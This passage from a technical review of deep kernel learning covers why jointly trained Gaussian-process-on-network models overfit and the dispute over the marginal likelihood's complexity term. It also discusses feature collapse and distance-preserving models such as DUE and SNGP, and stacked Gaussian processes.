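| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.14 | −1.29 |

With full batches, DKL scored below the ordinary network on three of the five data sets. The two models' typical test errors never differed by more than 0.02 on targets scaled to standard deviation 1, so the problem was mostly in the error bars. On Boston, DKL's error rounded to 0.00 on the training data but was 0.41 on the test data, so it was extremely confident in predictions that were often wrong.

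Minibatches improved DKL's score on every data set. On all but Kin40K they also lowered the training objective, contrary to the automatic-calibration claim. On Boston, for example, the objective per data point fell from 2.47 to 0.47 while the test score rose from −67.55 to −1.12. Part of that fall may be an artefact of comparing the exact marginal likelihood, used for full-batch training, with a lower bound on it, used for minibatches. But the same pattern appeared on Power and Protein, where both figures are lower bounds. Minibatched DKL had the best score on three data sets, and the plain GP, without a network, had the best score on Boston and Protein.

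Ober and colleagues conclude that DKL works in practice because of minibatches rather than the marginal likelihood. Small random batches make each training step noisy, which discourages overfitting. This effect, called implicit regularization, also occurs in ordinary networks but seemed to be stronger for DKL.

### Images and the batch size

If minibatch noise protects DKL, larger batches should make it perform worse. Ober and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs where the task is to predict the person's age. For each dataset, they pretrained a ResNet-18 with 10 output features, fitted a GP to the frozen features, and then tuned the network and GP together. They compared a batch size of 100 with a larger one, 200 for UTKFace and 500 for CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiments with data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies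 of the training images. The table gives the log likelihood on test data, with standard errors over three runs.

| Data set | Frozen, batch 100 | Tuned, batch 100 | Frozen, larger batch | Tuned, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | −7.55 ± 3.42 | −4.74 ± 1.35 | −5.36 ± 4.78 | −10.43 ± 2.94 |
| UTKFace, augmented | −0.92 ± 0.07 | −0.76 ± 0.03 | −0.63 ± 0.30 | −1.55 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.14 ± 0.00 | −1.13 ± 0.01 | −1.07 ± 0.01 | −1.45 ± 0.00 |
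| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.68 ± 0.00 | −0.64 ± 0.00 | −0.67 ± 0.02 | −0.84 ± 0.00 |

In every row, the tuned model was ahead with small batches and behind with large ones. On UTKFace without augmentation, the larger batch raised the tuned model's ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 and reduced its typical error from 0.38 to 0.34. But the model also became much more overconfident, so its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43.

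The reversal in this row could be chance, because the gap between the frozen and the tuned model is smaller than its standard error at both batch sizes. The ranking also depended on the number of features. With 5 features instead of 10, the frozen model scored 0.37 and the tuned model −2.61, even at a batch size of 100. The other three rows are much better evidence, because their large-batch gaps are well above their standard errors.

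Ober and colleagues also say that a GP on the last layer can be worse than no Bayesian treatment. For images, whether this holds depends on which ordinary network the GP model is compared with. On CIFAR-10, with augmentation and the larger batch, the tuned model scored −0.84, worse than the pretrained network's −0.70 but better than the −1.38 of an ordinary network trained for as many extra epochs. Most of the harm seems to come from continuing to train a network that already fits its data, and the GP reduced that harm.

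Batch size can't be the whole explanation either. In 2016, Wilson and colleagues used batches of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, ten times the larger batch here, and still found a slight benefit from joint tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that Ober and colleagues' network already classified nearly all of its training images correctly. A better fit could then add almost nothing to the ELBO, so tuning could raise it mainly by lowering the complexity penalty. Ober and colleagues give a similar explanation for an experiment on 5,000 handwritten digits with full batches, where DKL overfitted badly and the frozen version had the worst training loss but the best test accuracy.

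### Why the data-fit term is constant

To explain the overfitting, Ober and colleagues prove a general result about the marginal likelihood. Write the kernel as a signal variance s² times a correlation, let C be the matrix of correlations between training inputs, and let t = σ²/s² be the noise variance relative to the signal variance. With A = C + tI, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −(N/2) log s² − ½ log |A| − yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s²) + constant.

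Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

−N/(2s²) + yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s⁴) = 0, so s² = yᵀA⁻¹y/N.

Substituting this value into the data-fit term, −yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s²), gives exactly −N/2. This holds for any correlations and any targets, as long as training can adjust the signal variance and the noise freely, which it almost always can. In the toy problem N was 200, and the data-fit term settled around −100 in all five runs.

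So at the optimum, only the complexity penalty, (N/2) log s² + ½ log |A|, can differ between kernels. Ober and colleagues argue that s² can't be reduced much without worsening the fit, so training mainly reduces the determinant |A|. The determinant is small when the inputs are highly correlated, so a flexible enough kernel can reduce it by correlating all the training points, including unrelated ones.

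Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that this treats the fitted signal variance as if it were fixed. In fact it depends on the correlations and on the targets. When they substitute it into the objective, the quantity to minimize is

−log p(y) = (N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y/N) + ½ log |A| + constant,

and its first term again measures data fit. They add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel, for instance, a very long lengthscale makes the determinant tiny. If the determinant dominated, GPs would always choose long lengthscales and their fits would look almost like straight lines, which is not what happens.

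### A test with two points

The smallest possible case shows how large the disputed term is. Suppose there are two training points with correlation r. If both targets are 1, the negative log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

½ log((1 + t − r)/(1 + t + r)).

If the targets are 1 and −1, its sign is reversed. With t = 0.1, raising r from 0 to 0.9 changes the log marginal likelihood as follows, in natural-log units (nats).

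| Targets | From the determinant | From the signal variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +0.55 | +0.60 | +1.15 |
| 1 and −1 | +0.55 | −1.70 | −1.15 |

The determinant rewards correlation equally in both cases, as Ober and colleagues say. But the fitted signal variance falls from 0.91 to 0.50 when the targets are equal and rises from 0.91 to 5 when they are opposite. In the opposite case, the increase outweighs the determinant's effect, so Wilson and colleagues are right that the objective still discourages correlating points with different targets.

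However, r was fixed in this example, whereas training a neural network can change which points are correlated. Suppose the inputs x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 have targets 1, −1, 1 and −1. A squared-exponential kernel on x gains nothing from correlation at any lengthscale, because each point's nearest neighbours have the opposite target. A flexible network can instead map 1 and 3 close together in feature space, and 2 and 4 close together but far from the first pair. With a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and none between the pairs, the gain is 2.30 nats, and it would be the same if these targets had come from coin flips.

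The gain also grows without limit as the fitted noise shrinks. If the network maps the two members of each pair to identical features, the gain is log((2 + t)/t), which is 3.0 nats at t = 0.1 and 7.6 nats at t = 0.001. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which maximizing the marginal likelihood over the covariance matrix itself, without constraints, gives the empirical covariance of the data. For a single set of targets this is yyᵀ, a degenerate matrix that reproduces the training targets.

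Real-valued targets are rarely identical, but something similar can happen. If the network's feature is close to the target value, the GP only has to learn a straight line from feature to target. A long lengthscale then fits well, and all the correlations are close to 1. This may be what Ober and colleagues saw in their toy problem, and it would be consistent with both sides' formulas. The argument from lengthscales is also limited, because a lengthscale stretches all distances by the same factor. It can't bring points at 1 and 3 together without bringing a point at 2 closer to both, whereas a network can.

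The reply contains no new experiments, and in it Wilson and colleagues accept that DKL can overfit because it ignores uncertainty about the weights. The overfitting that Ober and colleagues measured is real even if their explanation of it was incomplete. It is still unclear how often a network trained by gradient descent finds such arrangements. The amount of data probably matters a great deal. A network can easily sort a data set of a few hundred points by outcome. The flight-delay data, however, have 5.9 million records and only eight input variables, so many flights must have similar inputs but different outcomes, and no network of reasonable size could sort them all.

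### Sampling the weights

The most direct remedy is to treat the network's weights as uncertain. A fully Bayesian version of DKL draws many sets of weights from their posterior distribution, instead of choosing the single best set, and averages their predictions, so a set whose features fit the data by coincidence is only one of many in the average.

Ober and colleagues did this for the toy problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method. The overfitting disappeared, even on the smaller subset of the data. The error bars outside the range of the data were wider than those of the plain GP.

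Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the whole data set at every step, so for images they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method adds random noise to minibatch training so that the weights keep moving among plausible values instead of settling on one. They kept 50 sets of weights. The results below are for a batch size of 100 without augmentation.

| Model | UTKFace, test log likelihood | CIFAR-10, test log likelihood | CIFAR-10, ECE |
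|---|---|---|---|
| Network, single weights | −48.73 | −2.05 | 0.18 |
| Network, sampled weights | 0.39 | −1.89 | 0.18 |
| DKL, single weights (tuned) | −4.74 | −1.13 | 0.15 |
| DKL, sampled weights | 0.42 | −1.11 | 0.13 |

On UTKFace, nearly all the improvement came from sampling, and the GP made no clear difference once the weights were uncertain. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the GP, while sampling added little and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With sampling, DKL also loses the advantage of predicting in a single pass through the network, because each prediction now requires 50 passes.

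In *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, Ober (2022) concludes more broadly that it is better to infer a distribution over as many parameters as possible than to optimize them. The rest of the thesis covers models that do this, including deep GPs. In their reply, Wilson and colleagues agree that a fully Bayesian treatment could help, but point out that it takes a lot of computation. They also report that full-batch DKL regularly performs well, even on small data sets, and recommend choosing between a frozen network, pretraining with joint tuning, and joint training from scratch depending on the problem.

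### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues, whose group includes Andrew Gordon Wilson, change the objective instead. The log marginal likelihood is a sum of predictions made one point at a time:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}).

The last terms resemble a real test, because the model predicts a new point after seeing almost all the data. The first terms measure how well the model predicts when it has seen almost nothing, which hardly matters to someone who has the whole data set. A model that starts out vague but learns quickly can score worse on the early terms and still predict better once it has seen most of the data. The conditional marginal likelihood omits the first m − 1 terms. If m is N, only the last term remains, and averaging it over all orderings of the data gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

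For DKL, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 90% of the training data and scored the predictions for the remaining 10%. They used small networks on regression data sets with 100 to 700 training points. The conditional marginal likelihood gave lower errors than the ordinary marginal likelihood when there were few points, and the gap closed as the number of points grew. Scoring a smaller share generally worked better, though the share did not affect the results strongly.

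They also tested models trained on one task and used to make predictions on a related one. For estimating the direction of a face in people who were not in the training data, the squared error with a squared-exponential kernel fell from 0.12 ± 0.04 to 0.066 ± 0.08. The second error bar is larger than the result, so this is weak evidence. For classifiers trained on one set of handwritten characters and tested on another, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with a second, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a linear kernel. Most of these differences are within the reported errors.

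The conditional version also does not prevent the overfitting that Ober and colleagues found, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, because training still fits the weights to the points being scored. In the four-point example, a network can place the third and fourth points next to the earlier points with the same targets, which raises the conditional score just as it raises the full one. The change corrects a tendency to underfit, in which the marginal likelihood is higher for a simple model because a more flexible one does badly on the early terms. This is consistent with the finding that the benefit was largest on small data sets.

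*Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (2026) trains deep kernels with an alternative objective, kernel alignment, which measures how closely the kernel matrix matches yyᵀ. For two points with equal targets, alignment rises from 0.71 to 1.00 as their correlation goes from 0 to 0.9. For opposite targets, it falls from 0.71 to 0.05. The objective therefore directly rewards the network for grouping the training points by target. This is useful when the grouping carries over to new inputs, which the training score doesn't measure.

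### Current practice

Recent applications mostly limit the network's freedom or add noise to its training. *DTI-GP* (2025), a model of which drugs interact with which proteins, uses fixed chemical fingerprints for the drugs and precomputed embeddings for the proteins. This leaves much less for the trainable network to learn, and training on minibatches regularizes it further. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) also cites the risk of overfitting and recommends minibatches with additional regularization. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026), which approximates a simulator of the heart, however, still trains the network and the kernel jointly on the log marginal likelihood. Other researchers constrain the network so that inputs that are far apart keep features that are far apart, which prevents the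 kind of folding in the four-point example.

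## How features collapse, and how distance can be preserved

In the four-point example, the network folded the training inputs so that points with equal targets came together. It can also give an input it has never seen the same feature as a training input. Suppose every input has two coordinates, and the targets in the training data depend only on the first. The network can then fit the data with the single feature g(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which drops the second coordinate. With one measurement at (0, 0) and the settings of the earlier single-measurement example, the GP's variance is 0.09 at both (0, 0) and (0, 100), because both inputs have the feature 0. A GP on the raw coordinates would have a variance of 1.00 at (0, 100).

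If the second coordinate never affects the outcome, the narrow error bar is correct. But if the training data only included values near 0, we can't tell from them whether a value of 100 matters, and the error bar should be wide. Test data from the same source won't reveal the problem, because they also contain only values near 0.

### Two claims about collapse

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed the model DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) to prevent this collapse. They blame DKL's objective, which they say pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points. This combines the claim that the objective pulls training points together with the claim that unseen inputs are mapped onto them.

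Their proof of the first claim extends Ober and colleagues' disputed argument about the complexity penalty, so it doesn't account for how merging points with different targets worsens the fit to the data. Merging points with equal targets does raise the marginal likelihood, as the four-point example showed.

The second claim doesn't follow from the proof, because the objective contains only training inputs. It neither rewards nor penalises mapping an unseen input close to the data. The evidence that such inputs do land on the data comes from experiments. In one, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two classes that form two clusters in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes.

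In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) show similar features in an ordinary classifier without a GP. So collapse doesn't require the GP's objective, and it can also affect a GP on a frozen network. They suggest that a classifier can keep lowering its loss by stretching the features along the directions that separate the classes, so that all other directions contribute very little to the distances between features.

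### Bounding distances from both sides

The usual remedy is to keep the distance between two feature vectors within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

A function with this property is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out collapse. In the example, (0, 0) and (0, 100) are 100 apart but have the same features, so no positive L₁ satisfies the lower bound. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

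Residual networks offer a way to get both bounds. Each block of such a network adds a correction to its input, h(x) = x + r(x). If the correction changes by at most α times as much as x does, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

To delete the second coordinate, a block would need the correction (0, −x₂), for which α is 1. A block with α = 0.5 can at most halve the coordinate, so the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 100) stay at least 50 apart, and a GP with lengthscale 1 still has high uncertainty at the second.

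However, the factors multiply from block to block. For their small examples, van Amersfoort and colleagues used four layers with a limit of 0.95. With these settings, the formula guarantees only that two inputs 100 apart end up between 0.0006 and 1,446 apart. A trained network may stay far from these extremes, but the guarantee alone is too weak to be very useful.

Spectral normalisation limits α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. At every training step, the algorithm estimates this factor, λ, and multiplies the matrix by c/λ if λ exceeds a chosen limit c. For example, if λ = 6 and c = 3, it halves all the weights. The usual activation functions don't increase distances, so limiting the spectral norms of the matrices also limits how much the correction can increase distances.

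Another way to get the two bounds is to penalize the network when its gradient departs from a fixed size, but this is only a soft constraint and can make training unstable. Reversible networks guarantee both bounds but need much more memory.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The argument for the lower bound holds only if α is below 1, but on images such a tight limit reduces accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, about the lowest value that still gave good accuracy. With c at 3, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

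Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature channel by its spread, can also stretch distances. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretching factors of up to about 12, and 95% of the factors were above 1. A convolution limited to stretching distances 3-fold, followed by a batch normalisation layer with a factor of 12, could stretch them 36-fold. DUE therefore also applies the limit to batch normalisation, which restores the upper bound on distances but not the lower one.

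The most basic gap is that image networks reduce the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the network in DUE outputs 640 features. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function from a higher to a lower number of dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. The paper also gives a method for finding collapsed pairs, which starts from any image and takes a small step in a direction that leaves the features unchanged to first order. The method then recomputes those directions and repeats, without doubling back. If the steps have size ε and add up to a distance C, the image moves by about C while the features change by only about Cε, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

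Smith and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee in its place. Downsampling removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. For example, averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels turns the rows 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 into the same row, 0.5, 0.5, but turns 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 into 1, 0 and 0, 1, which still differ. They prove that a residual block with α below 1 preserves the coarse part of the distance between two images, as long as the difference between the images is mostly coarse. For a whole network, the difference between the feature maps must also be mostly coarse at every stage, and they doubt that anyone can prove this without further assumptions. Their experiments suggest that the conclusion roughly holds in practice, including under the looser limits that people use.

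### DUE, step by step

DUE is deep kernel learning with inducing points on a constrained residual network. It works as follows:

1. Take a residual network without its output layer. For CIFAR-10 this is a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and all 640 of its features go to the GP. An earlier model, GPDNN, first reduced the features to 25, which makes collapse more likely.
2. Pass 1,000 random training examples through the untrained network. Group their features into M clusters and use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points. Use the average distance between the features as the initial lengthscale.
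3. For each minibatch, apply spectral normalisation and then take a joint gradient step on the ELBO, as in SVDKL. The inducing points move too, instead of staying on SVDKL's grid.
4. To classify an image, draw 32 sets of function values from the GP's posterior, turn each into class probabilities with a softmax, and average them. The entropy of the average, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, is the measure of uncertainty.

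The 32 draws need only one pass through the network. Training works without pretraining, which the DKL models of Ober and colleagues needed on the same images. Ten inducing points are enough for CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 95.6% with 10 and 95.5% with 1,000. This is probably because the trained features form about one cluster per class.

### SNGP, step by step

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, constrains the network in a similar way but approximates the GP differently. Instead of inducing points, it uses random Fourier features. These are D waves with random frequencies and offsets,

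φⱼ(h) = √(2/D) cos(wⱼᵀh + bⱼ),

where h is the network's feature vector, the entries of wⱼ are standard Gaussian draws, and bⱼ is uniform between 0 and 2π. Neither changes during training.

The dot product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 because 2 cos A cos B equals cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). Averaged over the random offsets, the second term vanishes. The first becomes the average of cos(wᵀ(h − h′)) over Gaussian w, which is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). With this approximation, the GP becomes Bayesian linear regression on D features, and Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024.

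The network and the output weights β then train together on the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on large β, with spectral normalisation at every step. Since the exact posterior for β has no closed form in classification, SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. For two classes and a standard Gaussian prior on β, its covariance V satisfies

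V⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. Because this is a sum over examples, the program can compute it in the final pass through the data.

Before conversion to a probability, the model's score for a new input has mean φᵀβ and variance φᵀVφ. Liu and colleagues divide the mean by √(1 + π/8 × variance), which moves uncertain predictions towards 50%. A mean of 3 gives a probability of 95% when the variance is 0, but 79% when it is 10. With more than two classes, the softmax can be averaged over random draws instead. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) replaces the softmax with functions that need no draws, and reports better uncertainty estimates for SNGP and similar methods.

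### Why SNGP's error bars can shrink without data

A GP can represent infinitely many independent patterns, so data in one region leave the function in distant regions undetermined. A model with D waves has only D weights, so once the data determine all of them, the function is known even in regions without data.

The smallest useful case has two waves, f(x) = w₁ cos x + w₂ sin x. Each weight has prior variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and there are n measurements at each of x = 0 and x = 1. The table compares the variance at x = 3 with that of an exact GP with a squared-exponential kernel.

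| Measurements at each point | Variance at x = 3, two waves | Variance at x = 3, exact GP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.97 |

With 1,024 waves the same thing happens, but it takes far more data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a regression problem with one input and a gap in the data. SNGP's error bar in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as in the middle of the data. DUE's error bar in the gap was about the same with either number of training points, because an inducing-point GP returns to its prior variance wherever the kernel values to all the inducing points are close to zero.

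In classification, the shrinking is slower. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an ambiguous example but only about 0.01 for one the model predicts with 99% confidence, so a thousand confident examples count about as much as 40 ambiguous ones. Inducing points have a weakness too. In a similar regression test by Liu and colleagues, the mean of an inducing-point GP didn't return to zero away from the data, while SNGP's output layer followed the exact GP closely apart from some ripples.

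### DUE on images and on treatment decisions

The main test of DUE used the model's uncertainty to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers in the SVHN data set. All models in the table used the same Wide ResNet design, and their results are averages over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks (deep ensemble) | 96.6% | 0.967 ± 0.005 |
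| SVDKL with DUE's constraints | 95.7% | 0.959 ± 0.001 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 ± 0.005 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 ± 0.006 |
| Plain network | 96.2% | 0.932 ± 0.008 |

DUE came close to the ensemble with a single network, though its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower than the plain network's. Its lead over SNGP is less certain. In their own later experiments with the same design, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.960 for SNGP and 0.946 for the plain network, using the highest class probability instead of the entropy. So the results for one method differ between the two groups about as much as the results differ between methods.

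The second test is closer to a real decision. The data describe about 750 infants from a health programme, and the task is to predict how much a treatment would help each one. This is possible only if the data include similar infants with and without the treatment. DUE predicts each infant's outcome with and without the treatment, takes the difference as the effect, and uses the variance of the difference as its uncertainty. The infants with the most uncertain predictions are referred to an expert, and the score is the typical error on the rest, measured against the true effects supplied by the benchmark.

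DUE's error was 0.91 when it deferred a random 10% of cases and 0.48 when it deferred the 10% it was most uncertain about. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76. On a harder version with 50% deferral and a shift between training and test data, the errors were 1.63 and 1.05 for DUE and 1.74 and 1.19 for the ensemble. DUE was better in both versions, but on the shifted data most of its lead was already present with random deferral, so most of it came from more accurate predictions rather than better error bars. The test didn't include an unconstrained DUE, so it can't show how much the constraint contributed.

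### Is spectral normalisation the cause?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared models with and without constraints on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With constraints, the AUROC rose from 0.498, which is chance, to 0.959 for SVDKL, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for GPDNN. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation, so the comparison changed the whole network along with the constraint. A plain Wide ResNet with neither a GP nor a constraint already reached 0.932.

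Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately on the same network. The table shows the AUROC for detecting foreign inputs, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Plain network | Spectral normalisation only | GP layer only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Requests a chatbot can't handle | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
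| DNA from unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, the GP layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement, including the improvement in calibration on corrupted images. Adding spectral normalisation on CIFAR-100 gives a gain of 0.011, which is smaller than the spread of about 0.02 between runs. On text and DNA, spectral normalisation does seem to help.

The 2020 paper had found that adding spectral normalisation to the GP layer helped on images as well, raising the area under the precision–recall curve, a related detection score, from 0.976 to 0.990 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.876 to 0.923 for CIFAR-100. The two papers also used different measures of uncertainty, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a benefit that depends on such details is not very robust. The text results are identical in both papers, so the later one doesn't confirm them independently.

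In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested DUE with no constraint, with residual connections, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The full constraint reduced collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. The constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue.

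Other work mostly agrees. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that an ordinary residual network has an AUROC against SVHN of 0.945 without spectral normalisation and 0.941 with it, and notes that the ablations in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) also showed little difference. For brain signals, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) finds no significant difference between normalising all the convolutional layers and normalising only the penultimate one. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) finds that applying spectral normalisation to layers indiscriminately can make detection worse.

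The one clear exception is in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), where spectral normalisation consistently improved detection for LeNet5, a small network trained on handwritten digits. But LeNet5 has no residual connections, so spectral normalisation gives it only the upper bound, which does not guarantee against collapse. Something else must explain the improvement.

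### Distance and meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network would preserve pixel distance, which is often a poor guide to meaning. For example, photographs of two different animals on the same lawn may be close together. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), who build on SNGP in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, concede that input distance may not be meaningful. They reply that the network can still transform the data into features whose distances are meaningful, and that training encourages this because it improves predictions.

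Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reply: if the ratio between meaningful distance and surface distance stays within limits, bounds on one imply looser bounds on the other. For example, if the ratio is always between 1/100 and 100, L₁ becomes 100 times smaller and L₂ 100 times larger, which greatly loosens bounds that were already loose. For two photographs of the same face, the ratio may be close to zero, which would make the upper bound useless.

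Foreign images are hardest to detect by pixel distance when they look like the training images but show different things. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data because it has similar pictures but different classes. They found an AUROC of 0.798 with SNGP and 0.795 with a plain network. Fortuin and colleagues also found no advantage for SNGP, though both models were at chance level in their test.

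Preserving distance can also make unusual inputs harder to classify, even though it makes them easier to detect. Charpentier and colleagues trained DUE on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on coloured ones. With the constraint, the network recognised the coloured digits less well. They attribute this to the constraint forcing the network to keep colour in its features, although colour has nothing to do with which digit it is.

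Data augmentation shows the network more directly which differences matter, because the altered copies keep the original's label. Using the augmentation method AugMix, Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978 for the network with only a GP layer, and from 0.960 to 0.976 for SNGP. Pretraining had a larger effect in the experiments of Charpentier and colleagues. For DUE on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet raised the average score for detecting inputs from five other data sets from 80 to 90 out of 100, and the accuracy from 72% to 82%. A well-pretrained residual network will therefore probably improve uncertainty estimates on images more than spectral normalisation will.

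## Stacked Gaussian processes as a prior over functions

A deep GP replaces the network with more GPs, so its features are random. This changes the prior over functions, and with too many layers, nearly all functions drawn from that prior can be flat.

### Building the chain

Let F₀(x) = x. Each layer applies a random function to the output of the layer below:

F_l(x) = f_l(F_{l−1}(x)), for l = 1, …, L.

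A layer of width D has D outputs, each an independent GP that takes the whole vector F_{l−1}(x) as input. Many authors add a little Gaussian noise between layers, and Salimbeni and Deisenroth absorb this noise into each layer's kernel. The measurement y is the output of the last layer plus noise.

Drawing a function from a two-layer prior at N inputs takes two steps. The first layer's values come from a Gaussian whose covariance is the N × N kernel matrix of the inputs. The outputs then come from a second Gaussian, whose kernel matrix is computed from the first layer's values and so differs from draw to draw. *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2014) points out that the result is still a valid random function, because adding more inputs doesn't change the distribution at the existing ones.

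With a squared-exponential kernel and signal variance 1, the output at any single input is a standard Gaussian, regardless of the first layer. The joint distribution at two inputs, however, is a mixture of Gaussians, because each draw of the first layer gives a different covariance. For two inputs one lengthscale apart, with lengthscale 1 in both layers, the difference between their first-layer values has variance 2(1 − e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.79. The difference between their outputs has variance 0.50, but its average fourth power is twice that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

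Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, prove that this holds generally. A zero-mean deep GP has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a GP with the same covariance, and extra layers strengthen both effects. Most functions drawn from the deep GP change little between two inputs, but a few change a lot.

### Smoothness that varies across the input space

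A stationary kernel, such as the squared exponential, depends only on the difference between two inputs, so it has the same lengthscale everywhere. It is poorly suited to a function that is flat apart from one sudden jump, because a short lengthscale makes the flat parts wiggle and a long one smooths out the jump.

A first layer can stretch some regions of the input space and compress others. If f₁ has a slope of 0.2 in one region and 5 in another, a second layer with lengthscale 1 behaves as if its lengthscale were 5 in the first region and 0.2 in the second. Pleiss and Cunningham fitted a two-layer deep GP with one hidden unit to a noisy step at x = 0. The fitted correlations were long-range on either side of the step and short-range near it, and the model reproduced the jump.

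Rudner, Sejdinovic and Gal (2020) emphasise in *Inter-domain Deep Gaussian Processes* that the layers can all be stationary. The whole prior is then stationary too, because steep regions are equally likely to occur anywhere. Their locations vary from draw to draw, and the data determine where they go. But Pleiss and Cunningham prove that stacking stationary layers gives a prior that can't make the outputs at two inputs negatively correlated. A single GP can, for example with a cosine kernel, which makes the outputs at inputs half a period apart move in opposite directions.

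### How variance passes through a layer

Suppose that the second layer's output, given a first-layer value h, has mean 2h and variance 0.1. If a network supplies h = 0.5 as a fixed feature, the prediction is 1.0 with variance 0.1. If the first layer is a GP that gives h a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the mean is still 1.0, but the law of total variance gives

variance = average variance given h + variance of the mean given h = 0.1 + 2² × 0.04 = 0.26.

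The two-standard-deviation error bar grows from ±0.63 to ±1.02. A steep layer therefore amplifies the uncertainty from the layer below. A flat layer reduces it, so a third layer with mean 0.5f and variance 0.1, where f is the second layer's output, would lower the total variance to 0.1 + 0.5² × 0.26 = 0.165.

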